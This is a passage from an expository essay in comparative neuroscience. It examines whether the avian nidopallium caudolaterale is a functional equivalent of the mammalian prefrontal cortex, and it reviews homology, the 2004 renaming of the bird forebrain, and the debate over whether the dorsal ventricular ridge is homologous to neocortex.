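# Criteria for Treating a Nonhomologous Brain Structure as a Functional Equivalent

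## What it means to call two brain structures functionally equivalent

Comparative neuroscientists often claim that a structure in one species' brain performs the same function as a structure in another's, even though the two structures did not evolve from the same structure in a common ancestor. The best-known case involves birds and mammals. Mammals depend on the prefrontal cortex (PFC), the front part of the neocortex, to hold information in mind for short periods and to control behaviour flexibly. Birds lack a neocortex, the six-layered sheet on the outside of the mammalian brain, but they have a region at the rear of the forebrain called the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL). Pigeons with NCL damage fail at some of the same tasks as mammals with prefrontal damage.

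*Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex*, a review of work on primates, rodents and birds, gives the usual description that the bird brain has no homologue of the PFC but has a "functional analog", which the review explains as a "structure with comparable functionality". That explanation is adequate for a review but too loose for most other purposes, because two structures can be comparable in one respect and very different in another. Making the claim precise requires some background on the animals, a definition of homology and a decision about what "function" means.

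### The animals and their brains

Mammals, reptiles and birds are all amniotes, the group of vertebrates that can reproduce without returning to water. Early amniotes split into two lines, one leading to mammals and the other to reptiles, including birds. Thirty molecular studies, which estimate ages from genetic differences between living species, put the split at a median of 319 million years ago, with a spread from 308.5 to 334.7 million. Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues (2025), in *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution*, argue that these dates are too recent, based on clawed footprints on a sandstone slab from Victoria, Australia, that is probably 354 to 359 million years old. Nearly all amniotes have claws, and their known extinct relatives just outside the group lacked them, so an amniote probably made the tracks. That would mean the split had happened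 by about that time. A single slab is limited evidence, but the molecular dates are not an independent check on it, because researchers calibrate them with the fossils already known. On either dating, bird and mammal brains have evolved separately for more than 300 million years.

Insects and octopuses are far more distant. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that their shared lineage split from the one leading to vertebrates between about 574 and 553 million years ago, and that insects and octopuses split from each other within the same interval. The uncertainty is larger than those figures suggest. The same paper dates the origin of the bilaterians, the wider group of animals with a left and a right side, to roughly 578 to 568 million years ago, whereas the earlier *Uncertainty in the Timing of Origin of Animals*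 gives a date that could fall before or after 635 million years ago. Much of the difference comes from which fossils the researchers accept as calibration points.

All vertebrates have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. According to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, the pallium is mostly layered in mammals and reptiles, is organized into nuclei (compact clusters of neurons) in birds, and has simpler arrangements in amphibians and fish. A common model divides the embryonic pallium into medial, dorsal, lateral and ventral sectors, though anatomists still dispute the number of sectors and how they match up between species. In mammals, the neocortex develops from the dorsal sector. In birds, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, the same sector became the hyperpallium, a cluster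 of nuclei at the top of the brain. The NCL instead belongs to the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a large mass that bulges into the fluid-filled ventricle in reptiles and birds. The DVR arises from the ventral sector, according to *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale*. All vertebrates also have basal ganglia, nuclei beneath the pallium that take part in selecting and learning actions. Insects have neither a pallium nor basal ganglia, but they have a central complex, a group of midline regions involved in heading, navigation and the control of movement.

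### Homology, convergence and the level of comparison

Homology is the sameness of a trait in two species because both inherited it from a common ancestor. The term predates the theory of evolution. In 1843 the anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals", whatever its form and function. Brigandt and Griffiths, in *The Importance of Homology for Biology and Philosophy*, point out that this definition identifies a part without specifying its condition. The vertebrate limb is the same part in a shrew, an elephant, and any vertebrate that uses it to burrow or fly. The definition therefore allows a part's function to change.

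Convergence is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. It is one form of homoplasy, which is any similarity that common ancestry does not explain, including coincidence. Convergence is common in brains. Nishikawa (2002) reports that cladistic analysis, which reconstructs family trees from the derived traits that species share, has revealed many brain structures that evolved several times, including some that earlier researchers had thought were homologous. The mistake is easy to make because similarity is usually what leads researchers to suspect common ancestry.

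Whether two structures are homologous also depends on the level at which they are compared. A bat's wing and a bird's wing are homologous as forelimbs, because bats and birds both inherited forelimbs from their last common ancestor. They are not homologous as wings, because that ancestor could not fly and the two lineages evolved wings separately. Brian Hall, an evolutionary developmental biologist quoted by Brigandt and Griffiths, advises biologists to state the level every time, for example "homologous as limbs, homologous as digits", or homologous as a gene network.

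Homologous genes can help build structures that are not homologous, which surprised the people who first discovered it. The camera eye of vertebrates and the compound eye of insects cannot have descended from a single ancestral eye, yet some of the same genes are critical in building both. Biologists use the term deep homology when separately evolved structures depend on inherited genetic programs in this way, an idea also used to compare the insect central complex with the vertebrate basal ganglia. Brigandt and Griffiths conclude that shared developmental genes are evidence that structures are homologous, but that other findings can defeat this evidence.

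Specifying the level of comparison also helps resolve much of the argument about the NCL and the PFC. They are homologous as pallium, since both are parts of a pallium inherited from the common ancestor of birds and mammals. They are probably not homologous as areas within the pallium. Güntürkün (2005), in *Avian and mammalian "prefrontal cortices"*, cites strong positional and genetic arguments against homology at this level and concludes that the two are "very likely not homologous" in the sense of continuous descent. This conclusion does not depend on resolving the dispute over the origin of the DVR. Some anatomists match the DVR with the mammalian claustrum and amygdala and others with the temporal neocortex, but neither match would make the NCL the homologue of the frontal neocortex in particular.

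Comparing cell types gives a third answer. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, found that inhibitory neurons, which damp the activity of other neurons, develop in much the same way across amniotes, while most excitatory neurons have diversified. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared cell atlases of chickens, mice and reptiles and likewise found that birds share most of their inhibitory types with the other groups. Both studies covered the pallium at large, and neither was designed to match the NCL with the PFC. But given their results, it is quite possible that two nonhomologous areas contain many homologous cells.

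### Which sense of "function"

"Function" has at least three meanings in biology, and two brain structures can be functionally equivalent in one sense but not in another.

A part's activity is what it does, regardless of how the rest of the animal uses it. Some neurons, for instance, keep firing after a stimulus has disappeared. A part's role is what it contributes to the larger system, as when that continued firing lets a pigeon remember which colour it saw until it has to choose. A part's selected function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the animal's ancestors. Traditionally, two traits are called analogous when selection has shaped them for the same function, so the phrase "functional analogue" implies something about evolutionary history that many neuroscientists who use it may not intend.

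The philosopher Alan Love distinguished activity from use in a 2007 paper, one of those that Brigandt and Griffiths introduce. He asked what it could mean for a function, rather than a structure, to be homologous, and argued that the relevant notion in molecular developmental biology is homology of activity. For example, a protein may bind the same stretch of DNA in a cell that is building an eye and in a cell that is building a limb. The activity is the same and may well be inherited, but its use differs. The same activity therefore doesn't guarantee the same role, and a brain can put inherited activities to new uses.

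The claim about the NCL needs the sense of role. Activity will not do, and the mammalian evidence that Güntürkün reviews makes this plain. Neurons that fire throughout a delay are common in the PFC, but they turn up in parietal and inferotemporal cortex as well, areas towards the back and side of the brain. If sustained firing were enough, the NCL would have a claim to be the equivalent of those areas too. What sets the PFC apart is mostly its contribution. Damage to it reliably disrupts performance on tasks with a delay, and damage to other cortical areas does so less or not at all. (The firing is also stronger in the PFC and withstands distraction better, so activity has something to add.)

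Selected function is too demanding a criterion for functional equivalence. Showing that selection favoured the NCL and the PFC for the same effect would require evidence about how ancestors in two lineages lived across hundreds of millions of years, whereas a role can be studied in living animals. Güntürkün does appeal to selection, suggesting that species under the same pressure may arrive at the same solution. But that is a hypothesis about why the equivalence arose, and the structures could be equivalent even if it is wrong. Paul Griffiths argues more generally in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation* that much of the functional language in biology refers to actual causal roles, and that biology could not do without it.

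Structure A in one species is the functional equivalent of structure B in another, with respect to a stated role, if A contributes to that role in its own brain as B does in its own. The role has to be stated because an area usually has several and may match its counterpart in only some of them. The definition does not depend on ancestry, so homologous structures could also satisfy it, though the interesting cases are the nonhomologous ones.

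How alike the two contributions must be depends on how finely one describes them. At a coarse level they match, because birds without a working NCL and mammals without a working PFC both do badly at remembering things over a delay. A finer description includes the mechanism, and Güntürkün finds a match there too. In both areas dopamine, a signalling chemical that alters how neurons respond to their other inputs, acts through D1 receptors to help already active neurons keep firing. At a still finer level the two areas differ, because the NCL lacks the columnar circuitry of the cortex. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* acknowledges this difference but still calls the NCL the functional counterpart of the PFC. The two claims are consistent because the areas play the same role down to a certain level of detail, and a careful claim of equivalence should include that level.

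Brigandt and Griffiths report an objection to the whole idea of functional equivalence from the philosopher Mohan Matthen. Using examples from vision, he argues that a functional definition of a psychological trait is vague until it specifies the animals it applies to. In his view, the functions that matter to science are those of avian vision or primate vision, each the product of a particular history. If he is right, "the same role" in a crow and a monkey may just be a role described too loosely to show the differences. I think this is a serious worry about words like "cognition" or "executive control".

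This objection has less force against a role that researchers can define with a similar task in both animals. Working memory, the holding and handling of information over short periods, nearly meets this condition. Psychologists defined it more or less independently for pigeons and for humans, and Güntürkün cites a comparison in which the two definitions differ only in that the human one includes language. He narrows the role further, to only maintaining information, before he compares the mechanisms.

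### Why homology and function come apart

Homologous parts often do different things. Brigandt and Griffiths give the example of crab gills and fly wings, which are homologous because both descend from appendages that the common ancestor used for exchanging oxygen. Nonhomologous parts can also do the same thing, as with the wings of bats and birds. The comparative neurobiologist Georg Striedter titled a 2002 paper on the subject "Brain homology and function: an uneasy alliance", and the bird forebrain illustrates the difficulty. The hyperpallium is homologous to the neocortex as dorsal pallium, but the NCL, which lies in a different sector, plays the role of the prefrontal neocortex.

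A shared role is weak evidence that two structures are homologous, and a lack of homology is not evidence against a shared role. Some writers confuse the two. *A histological and diceCT-derived 3D reconstruction of the avian visual thalamofugal pathway* calls the NCL the suggested "homolog" of the PFC because of its dopamine supply, its connections and the convergence of several senses there. Other papers cite the same evidence for functional equivalence. Such similarities can also be used to support more than one theory of descent. Striedter's *The telencephalon of tetrapods in evolution* (1997) argues that rival homologies for the neocortex and the DVR coexisted for so long because adult brains differ so much between the groups that each author could cite a different subset of the similarities.

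Ancestry still matters to a claim of equivalence because it affects what one can infer. Homologous structures tend to share a cluster of properties because of common descent and shared development, so a biologist who finds several of these properties in a new species has some reason to expect the rest. Convergence does not generally justify this inference. The NCL resembles the PFC in its dopamine supply, but that alone gives little reason to expect the same rhythms during sleep, so researchers have to check each resemblance separately.

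If only a few kinds of neural machinery can do a given job, then two structures that do the job probably share machinery too. Güntürkün concluded in 2005 that the "degrees of freedom" for keeping a stimulus in mind are very small. In *Why birds are smart*, Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024) extend this idea to complex cognition, proposing four features that evolved convergently in birds and mammals and may be hard to replace. But two lineages are a small sample, and they are not wholly independent. Güntürkün suggests that peculiarities of the dopamine system may account for some of the convergence. Birds and mammals both have D1 receptors, and if they inherited them, then part of what looks like convergence is an old mechanism that both lineages put to use. This dispute parallels the philosophical question of multiple realization, which is whether the same function can have different physical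 bases.

Researchers have offered five kinds of evidence that the NCL is the functional equivalent of the PFC:

- Connectivity: the NCL, like the PFC, is a hub that exchanges connections with sensory, associative, limbic and premotor areas, as *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* describes.
- Lesion effects: pigeons with a damaged NCL do badly on tasks that require them to remember something over a delay, including a task that they cannot solve by remembering a place.
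- Neurochemistry: the NCL receives the densest supply of dopamine in the bird pallium, and anatomists usually identify it by that supply.
- Response properties: single neurons in the NCL of pigeons and crows behave like monkey prefrontal neurons during working memory, decisions and the use of abstract rules, and *“Prefrontal” Neuronal Foundations of Visual Asymmetries in Pigeons* goes so far as to call their properties identical.
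- Dynamics: researchers compare the rhythms and coordinated activity of whole populations of neurons, for which *Characterization of Low-Frequency Local Field Potential Activity and Functional Network Organization* recorded slow electrical fluctuations in the NCL of pigeons moving through a maze.

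## How the bird forebrain was reclassified as pallium

Until 2004 the NCL was called the "neostriatum caudolaterale". The striatum is a large part of the mammalian basal ganglia, so the old name implied that the NCL belonged to the basal ganglia instead of the pallium. Most of the other large regions of the bird forebrain had similar names. These names came from a theory of brain evolution that the German anatomist Ludwig Edinger developed in the decades around 1900, and bird researchers kept using them long after they had stopped believing it.

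### Edinger's scheme

Edinger compared thin sections of fish, amphibian, reptile, bird and mammal brains, using new stains that showed nerve cells and fibres in detail. In *Vorlesungen über den Bau der nervösen Zentralorgane des Menschen und der Tiere* (1908), he divided the nervous system into two parts. The palaeencephalon, or old brain, runs from the spinal cord to the olfactory lobe and includes the striatum. Every vertebrate has one, and Edinger thought its basic plan was the same in all of them. The neencephalon, or new brain, appeared later. He traced it from small beginnings in sharks or amphibians, through the first well-layered cortex in reptiles, to the human cerebrum, which he took to be the basis of all higher mental functions. He cited the ostrich as an animal with little besides the old brain.

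This view of birds came mostly from how the tissue looked. In mammals, a layered sheet of cells surrounds the unlayered nuclei of the basal ganglia. The bird cerebrum (the largest part of the forebrain) consists mainly of unlayered nuclei, with no apparent sheet around them. Shimizu (2009), in *Why Can Birds Be So Smart?*, adds that these nuclei lie below and to the side of the ventricle, as the mammalian basal ganglia do. Early anatomists therefore concluded that birds had enormous basal ganglia and very little pallium. They also believed that the basal ganglia controlled instinct and that birds acted almost entirely on instinct, so the anatomy and the behaviour seemed to confirm each other. But there was little reliable research on animal learning at the time, and much of the evidence was anecdotal.

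The names followed from the theory. Edinger's collaborator Ariëns Kappers revised them, and a 1936 textbook he wrote with Huber and Crosby made them standard. In this scheme, fish had a paleostriatum, the forerunner of the mammalian globus pallidus. Amphibians added an archistriatum, which became the amygdala, and reptiles added a neostriatum, which became the caudate and putamen, the two main parts of the mammalian striatum. Birds then added a hyperstriatum that no other animal had. The prefixes were meant to give the order in which the parts appeared, but Jarvis, Güntürkün, Bruce and colleagues (2005) point out in *Avian brains and a new understanding of vertebrate brain evolution* that Edinger and Ariëns Kappers confused the Greek, using "palaeo-" for the oldest parts and "archi-" for the merely old ones. Edinger's group made a partial exception to the theory for the bump on top of the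 bird brain, which they regarded as cortex and in 1903 named "cortex frontalis". Ariëns Kappers's group later gave it a striatal name too, hyperstriatum accessorium.

Jarvis and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the *scala naturae*, the ancient idea that living things form a single ladder from lower to higher. The historian Patton (2014), in *Ludwig Edinger*, calls this a caricature and notes that most of the modern history of Edinger's work comes from the neuroanatomists who replaced his theory. Edinger's own text largely supports Patton. Edinger wrote that brain parts develop according to an animal's way of life. For example, the cerebella of land turtles are often half the size of those of swimming turtles. He also denied that one could read ancestry from brain structure. He made an exception for the forebrain, where he thought he could trace a steady rise without relapses, and he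 based his account of the bird brain on that exception.

### The evidence against the scheme

A few anatomists, including Rose, Kuhlenbeck and Källén, never accepted the scheme. Harvey Karten and William Hodos worried that the old terms would promote the idea that the bird cerebrum was almost all basal ganglia. They said so in the introduction to their 1967 atlas of the pigeon brain, the first comprehensive attempt to name all its parts. They used the terms anyway because everyone else did, and later atlases copied their terminology.

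The first strong evidence was chemical. The mammalian striatum is rich in acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down the signalling chemical acetylcholine, and in dopamine, which arrives through the fibres of midbrain neurons. If the neostriatum, archistriatum and hyperstriatum of birds were really striatum, they should have been rich in both. Researchers in the 1960s found high levels only in a much smaller area near the base of the cerebrum, made up of the paleostriatum augmentatum and the neighbouring lobus parolfactorius.

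Later work on neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use as signals, supported the same boundary. In the mammalian striatum, neurons containing substance P project to the substantia nigra and the internal part of the globus pallidus, while neurons containing enkephalin project to the external part. In birds, both populations are concentrated in the same small area at the base, and they project to different types of cell in the neighbouring paleostriatum primitivum. This is better evidence than a single chemical, because the match includes where each population sends its fibres.

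Embryos gave more direct evidence of the tissue's origin than adult chemistry could. In mammals, the part of the embryonic forebrain that becomes the striatum expresses the genes *Dlx1* and *Dlx2*, and the part that becomes the globus pallidus also expresses *Nkx2.1*. Birds have the same two zones, which give rise to the same small area at the base of the cerebrum. *Revised Nomenclature for Avian Telencephalon and Some Related Brainstem Nuclei* (Reiner, Perkel and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with a ten-day chick embryo in which *Dlx2* is active along the lower part of the cerebral wall but not in the tissue above it.

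The upper tissue expresses genes typical of the mammalian pallium, such as *PAX6* and *TBR1*. One detailed study found no expression of a third pallial gene, *EMX1*, in the bird neostriatum. That matters for deciding which part of the mammalian pallium the region corresponds to, but the other genes still indicate that it is pallium. Embryologists also disagreed about how much of the archistriatum was pallial, until researchers found that the whole of it in adult birds expresses two further genes specific to the pallium.

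Studies of connections helped show what the misnamed regions do. From the mid-1960s, researchers traced visual fibres from the thalamus, the relay beneath the cerebrum, to a cell group in the neostriatum called the ectostriatum, and auditory fibres to another called Field L. The mammalian neocortex gets its sensory input from the thalamus in much the same way. Other fibres run from the archistriatum and the hyperstriatum accessorium to the brainstem and spinal cord neurons that control movement, like the long motor pathways of the neocortex. The resemblance isn't complete, since touch information from the beak and face reaches the neostriatum directly from the hindbrain, bypassing the thalamus.

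Shimizu counts behaviour as a further reason for rejecting the old view. Pigeons can memorize up to 725 visual patterns, and New Caledonian crows make tools from leaves to get food. These findings refute the belief that birds live by instinct, but they are weaker evidence about anatomy because they don't identify the tissue responsible. A defender of the old view could have replied that the basal ganglia can support more complex behaviour than Edinger supposed. This would have been partly true, since Jarvis and colleagues report that the striatum takes part in motor learning in both birds and mammals. The behavioural findings mostly removed a reason for believing the old view, and the case against it depends on the forebrain's chemistry, embryology and connections.

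The lack of layers had also never been good evidence that this part of the bird forebrain was not pallium. The mammalian pallium includes the claustrum (a thin sheet of cells beneath the neocortex) and part of the amygdala, and neither has layers like those of the neocortex. Jarvis and colleagues estimate from sections of pigeon and zebra finch brains that the pallium makes up about 75% of the bird cerebrum.

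### The forum and the new names

By the end of the century the names were causing practical problems. Shimizu recalls that researchers who worked on mammals often compared the whole bird cerebrum with the basal ganglia and assumed that birds lacked the equipment for complex cognition. A small group of bird specialists began working on a revision in the late 1990s. After two years of preparation, 28 researchers met at Duke University from 18 to 20 July 2002 and agreed on new names for more than 30 brain areas. Reiner and colleagues published the full list in 2004 with the evidence for each change. In 2005 Jarvis and colleagues, signing as the Avian Brain Nomenclature Consortium, explained the revision to neuroscientists in general.

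| Old name | New name | Homology implied by the new name |
|---|---|---|
| Paleostriatum primitivum | Globus pallidus | To the mammalian globus pallidus |
| Paleostriatum augmentatum | Lateral striatum | To the striatum, but not to the putamen in particular |
| Lobus parolfactorius (most of it) | Medial striatum | To the striatum, but not to the caudate in particular |
| Nucleus tegmenti pedunculopontinus, pars compacta | Substantia nigra, pars compacta | To the mammalian structure of that name |
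| Hyperstriatum accessorium | Hyperpallium apicale | To the pallium as a whole |
| Hyperstriatum ventrale | Mesopallium | To the pallium as a whole |
| Neostriatum | Nidopallium | To the pallium as a whole |
| Neostriatum caudolaterale (NCL) | Nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) | To the pallium as a whole |
| Archistriatum (most of it) | Arcopallium | To the pallium as a whole |
| Posterior archistriatum | Posterior pallial amygdala | To the amygdala |

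For the basal ganglia and the midbrain cells that supply them with dopamine, the forum adopted mammalian names wherever it thought it had found the mammalian structure, even when the name was a poor description. "Substantia nigra" means "black substance", and the bird version is not as dark as the human one, but the forum thought a shared name was worth the inaccuracy. The evidence for these homologies was unusually complete. The structures matched in position, chemistry and connections, and in most cases turtles, lizards or crocodilians had a comparable structure too, which makes it more likely that mammals, birds and reptiles inherited it from a common ancestor.

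In mammals, the neurons that project to the substantia nigra and those that project to the globus pallidus are mixed throughout the caudate and the putamen. In birds, most of the first kind are in the medial striatum and most of the second are in the lateral striatum. Reiner and colleagues therefore concluded that the two bird regions together are homologous to the mammalian dorsal striatum, but that neither is the counterpart of the caudate or the putamen alone.

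### Why the pallial names are neutral

The forum was much more cautious about the pallium. Its members agreed that the nidopallium and its neighbours are homologous "as a field" to the part of the mammalian brain that includes the neocortex, the claustrum and the pallial amygdala. They could not agree on which bird region corresponds to which mammalian one, because the dispute over the DVR was unresolved. Jarvis and colleagues found the evidence too weak to base the names on any of the rival proposals, including Karten's equivalent-cell hypothesis, which matches cell groups in the DVR with layers of the neocortex. Reiner and colleagues add that one-to-one matches may not exist in some cases, because the two lineages have diverged so far.

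The forum avoided words such as "cortex" and chose prefixes that describe shape, size or position. "Nido-" means "nest", because the other pallial structures sit in the nidopallium, and "arco-" refers to the arched upper edge of the arcopallium. Many of the new terms kept the old abbreviations, which made the older literature easier to follow. Jarvis and colleagues designed the system so that researchers could add a specific homology later if better evidence appeared. Later research has challenged some of the boundaries. *Morphology, biochemistry and connectivity of Cluster N and the hippocampal formation*, a study of the garden warbler that uses the 2004 names, reports that surveys of gene activity in zebra finches found that parts of the hyperpallium closely resemble the upper mesopallium, and that this led researchers to propose fewer hyperpallial divisions.

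Function also affected the naming. Edinger and many later anatomists had compared the archistriatum with the amygdala, and the forum accepted this comparison for the posterior part. The connections of the rest mainly involve the body's movements and sensations, whereas the mammalian amygdala has more to do with internal organs and emotion. Reiner and colleagues report a concern that calling this region "amygdala" would mislead readers even if the homology were proved, because the word suggests a function as well as an ancestry. The concern is reasonable, but it means that a missing mammalian name does not always show that the forum had rejected a homology.

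### What the names leave out

In the 2004 list, Reiner and colleagues mention the NCL's chemical and functional similarities to the PFC and say that researchers attribute them to "analogy due to parallel evolution", which in the terms used here is a claim of functional equivalence through convergence. The new name indicates only that the region is pallium and lies towards the back and side of the nidopallium, and does not reflect this claim. The forum said it liked the name because the abbreviation stayed the same.

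The similarities between the NCL and the PFC are of the same kinds as those used to correct the map of the basal ganglia. A strong dopamine supply helped to show that the paleostriatum augmentatum is homologous to the mammalian striatum, and the NCL's dopamine supply is part of the argument for its equivalence to the PFC. Both arguments also draw on connections and behaviour. Dopamine alone could not show whether the regions were homologous or only functionally equivalent, so the conclusions depended on other evidence. For the striatum, embryonic origin and position agreed with the chemistry, and reptiles had a similar structure. For the NCL, position and genes count against a specific homology with the PFC, so the shared chemistry has to support a claim about what the region does.

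The new names alone don't reliably show whether a bird region is homologous to a particular mammalian region or only analogous to it. "Lateral striatum" implies common descent, but "nidopallium caudolaterale" (NCL) implies it only at the level of the pallium and doesn't indicate any comparison with the PFC. "Hyperpallium" doesn't indicate that region's homology with the neocortex. The old name of the NCL falsely implied a specific homology. Reiner and colleagues write that most of the bird cerebrum is "neurochemically, hodologically, and functionally comparable" to the neocortex, claustrum and pallial amygdala ("hodologically" means "in its connections"). "Comparable" could refer to shared ancestry or to a shared role, and only their later discussion makes clear that they claim homology for the pallium as a whole and analogy for the NCL and the PFC.

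## Whether the dorsal ventricular ridge is homologous to neocortex

The 2004 forum left open what the DVR corresponds to in mammals. Because the NCL is part of the DVR, the answer affects the explanation for the NCL's resemblance to the PFC. If neurons in the DVR and the neocortex descend from the same ancestral cells, birds and mammals may have inherited some of that resemblance. Otherwise, more of it is due to convergence.

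### The two accounts

Harvey Karten traced circuits in the brains of pigeons in the 1960s, and later in owls, chickens and other birds. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, he found that circuits in the dorsal ventricular ridge resembled those of the neocortex, and in 1969 he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor.

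Karten's equivalent-cell hypothesis matches bird and mammalian neurons by their position in a circuit. In the neocortex, layer 4 neurons receive input from the thalamus, neurons in layers 2 and 3 connect areas within the cortex, and neurons in layers 5 and 6 send output to the rest of the brain. In the DVR, the entopallium (formerly the ectostriatum) and Field L receive the input, the surrounding nidopallium makes the intermediate connections, and the arcopallium sends the output. Karten proposed that each group of bird neurons descends from the same ancestral cell type as its mammalian counterpart, although the cells ended up in layers in mammals and mostly in separate clusters in birds.

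The hypothesis also matches whole regions to areas of the neocortex. According to *A hypothesis for the evolution of the upper layers of the neocortex*, one route from the thalamus carries visual and touch information to the hyperpallium, which Karten and others compared with the visual and somatosensory cortex. A second route carries sound and a separate stream of visual information to the DVR, which they compared with areas of the temporal neocortex that receive similar input.

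Bruce and Neary and the anatomist Luis Puelles developed the rival claustroamygdalar account, which gives the DVR a different ancestry. Puelles compared embryos at various stages and found that the DVR and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium. The neocortex and the hyperpallium come from the dorsal sector. The lateral sector becomes the claustrum and the neighbouring insular cortex in mammals, and the mesopallium, the upper part of the DVR, in birds. In mammals, the ventral sector becomes mainly the pallial amygdala and the piriform cortex, which processes smell. In birds, it becomes the nidopallium and, on most versions of the account, the arcopallium.

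Both accounts allow that the hyperpallium is homologous to neocortex. They make different predictions about the DVR:

| Evidence | Equivalent-cell hypothesis | Claustroamygdalar account |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | The DVR and the neocortex share a chain of input, intermediate and output neurons because their common ancestor had one | Similar chains can evolve twice, so they are weak evidence of descent |
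| Gene expression | Input neurons of the DVR resemble layer 4, intermediate neurons resemble layers 2 and 3, and output neurons resemble layers 5 and 6 | The mesopallium resembles the claustrum, and the rest of the DVR resembles the amygdala and piriform cortex |
| Embryonic origin | The same cell type can arise in different sectors | The DVR and the neocortex arise in different sectors, so they are not homologous as regions |

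The two sides weigh this evidence differently partly because they use "homology" differently. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* notes that some researchers use the word for shared embryonic origin, others for shared gene expression and others for shared connections, and that these can vary independently. Embryologists have good reason to start with origin, because adult brains differ enormously while the same patterning genes are active in similar places in the early embryos of distantly related animals. Anatomists who study adult circuits have a reason to start with cell types, since a neuron could keep its identity even if its position changed.

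Rueda-Alaña and colleagues explicitly require homologous neurons to share a developmental history, and they classify neurons with matching gene activity but different origins as convergent. They acknowledge that other researchers would call the same neurons homologous. Gene expression alone therefore cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides would draw opposite conclusions even from a perfect match.

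### From marker genes to whole cells

Dugas-Ford, Rowell and Ragsdale (2012) tested Karten's hypothesis in *Cell-type homologies and the origins of the neocortex*. They chose genes that mark particular cortical layers in several mammals and looked for them in turtles and birds. The review *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* describes the results. In birds, the layer 4 markers *EAG* and *RORB* appeared in the entopallium, Field L and the part of the hyperpallium that receives thalamic input. The layer 5 marker *ER81* appeared in the hyperpallium and arcopallium. In the turtle's dorsal cortex, the layer 4 markers appeared towards the front and the layer 5 marker mostly in the rear two thirds. The zones overlapped slightly, but no neuron there carried both kinds of marker.

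This is what Karten's hypothesis predicts, but according to the review it is also compatible with the claustroamygdalar account. The input and output neurons of the neocortex might correspond only to those in the hyperpallium and turtle dorsal cortex, and the DVR could have its own input and output neurons that use some of the same genes.

Single-cell sequencing, which measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, allows a stricter test. Zaremba and colleagues found a group of *RORB* neurons in the sensory input areas of the chicken nidopallium, much as the marker study would suggest. But across the whole set of genes, these neurons closely resembled cells in the mouse piriform cortex that receive signals from the olfactory bulb, not layer 4 neurons of the neocortex. They suggested that neurons with an old role in processing smell had come to use some of the same genes as neocortical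 input neurons.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found a similar problem in chick embryos, where some excitatory neurons expressed individual genes typical of a cortical layer, but no group of them expressed the combination that identifies a cortical cell type. *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues* also reports that genes specific to the deep layers in mammals are expressed in different patterns in the chick, even though the output fibres of the arcopallium resemble those of layer 5. The marker study therefore established that birds and mammals use some of the same genes in input and output neurons, but it is weaker evidence that the neurons themselves are homologous.

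Tosches and colleagues (2018) had already compared whole gene profiles in *Evolution of pallium, hippocampus, and cortical cell types revealed by single-cell transcriptomics in reptiles*. According to the summary by Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, turtles' inhibitory neurons matched those of mammals, but their excitatory neurons had no one-to-one counterparts. Some turtle neurons resembled those in the upper layers of the neocortex and others resembled those in the deep layers, but both kinds sat in the same layer of the turtle's dorsal cortex. Zaremba and colleagues count this work as support for the embryological account.

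Colquitt and colleagues (2021) sampled the songbird pallium, including HVC, a song area that, like the NCL, lies in the rear of the nidopallium. HVC's excitatory neurons resembled cells in the piriform cortex, the amygdala and several neocortical layers, with the closest match in layers 2 and 3. This is the result most favourable to a cell-level link between the rear nidopallium and the neocortex, but HVC is specialized and may not be typical of the region around it.

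### When and where the neurons arise

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. To estimate when neurons were born, they injected chick embryos on day 4, 6 or 8 with EdU, a substance that dividing cells incorporate into their DNA, and later located the neurons that carried it.

In the mouse neocortex, output neurons arise before the input neurons of layer 4, and the intermediate neurons of layers 2 and 3 arise last. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the input neurons of the entopallium arise first, and the last neurons to arise at that level stay in the medial nidopallium, outside the sensory circuit. A single progenitor cell in the mouse can produce all the excitatory cell types in the cortical circuit, whereas the chick needs at least two progenitors in different places, one for the entopallium and nidopallium and another for the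 arcopallium.

In geckos, the input neurons of the DVR arose first, as in the chick, while the output neurons of the dorsal cortex arose first, as in the mouse. This fits the claustroamygdalar account well, under which the gecko's dorsal cortex should correspond to neocortex. But the team had only two or three gecko embryos per stage and did no statistical tests on the gecko data.

The argument from birth order depends on homologous circuits keeping their order of assembly. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues cite the cerebellum, whose neurons arise in the same sequence across amniotes. But two of their results show that the order can change. The hyperpallium arises from the same embryonic sector as the neocortex, yet its neurons arise mostly in the middle and late stages and settle in all three of its functional divisions, whatever their birth date. Most neurons in Field L also arise late, although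 Field L receives thalamic input like the entopallium, whose neurons arise early. If sensory areas within one bird can differ this much, a difference between a bird and a mouse is weaker evidence against common descent than it first appears. The stronger evidence is that the dorsal ventricular ridge and the neocortex arise from different embryonic sectors.

The team also grew random model networks by adding neurons in the order and at the rates found in each species. The chick and mouse networks developed similar spontaneous activity despite their different orders. In each species, the real order also scored higher than shuffled ones on a measure of how random the wiring was. The team inferred that similar functional demands had shaped both circuits. This is plausible, but the model wired both networks by the same random rule, which makes the similar activity less surprising. The similar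 activity could also come from a circuit that both species inherited and whose order of assembly later changed.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concede that their method "cannot definitively rule out homology", because the ancestor of amniotes might already have had the circuit and its development might have diverged afterwards. They consider convergence more parsimonious, partly because nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians and because later work did not confirm an earlier report of one in fish.

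### What birds and mammals share, and what has diverged

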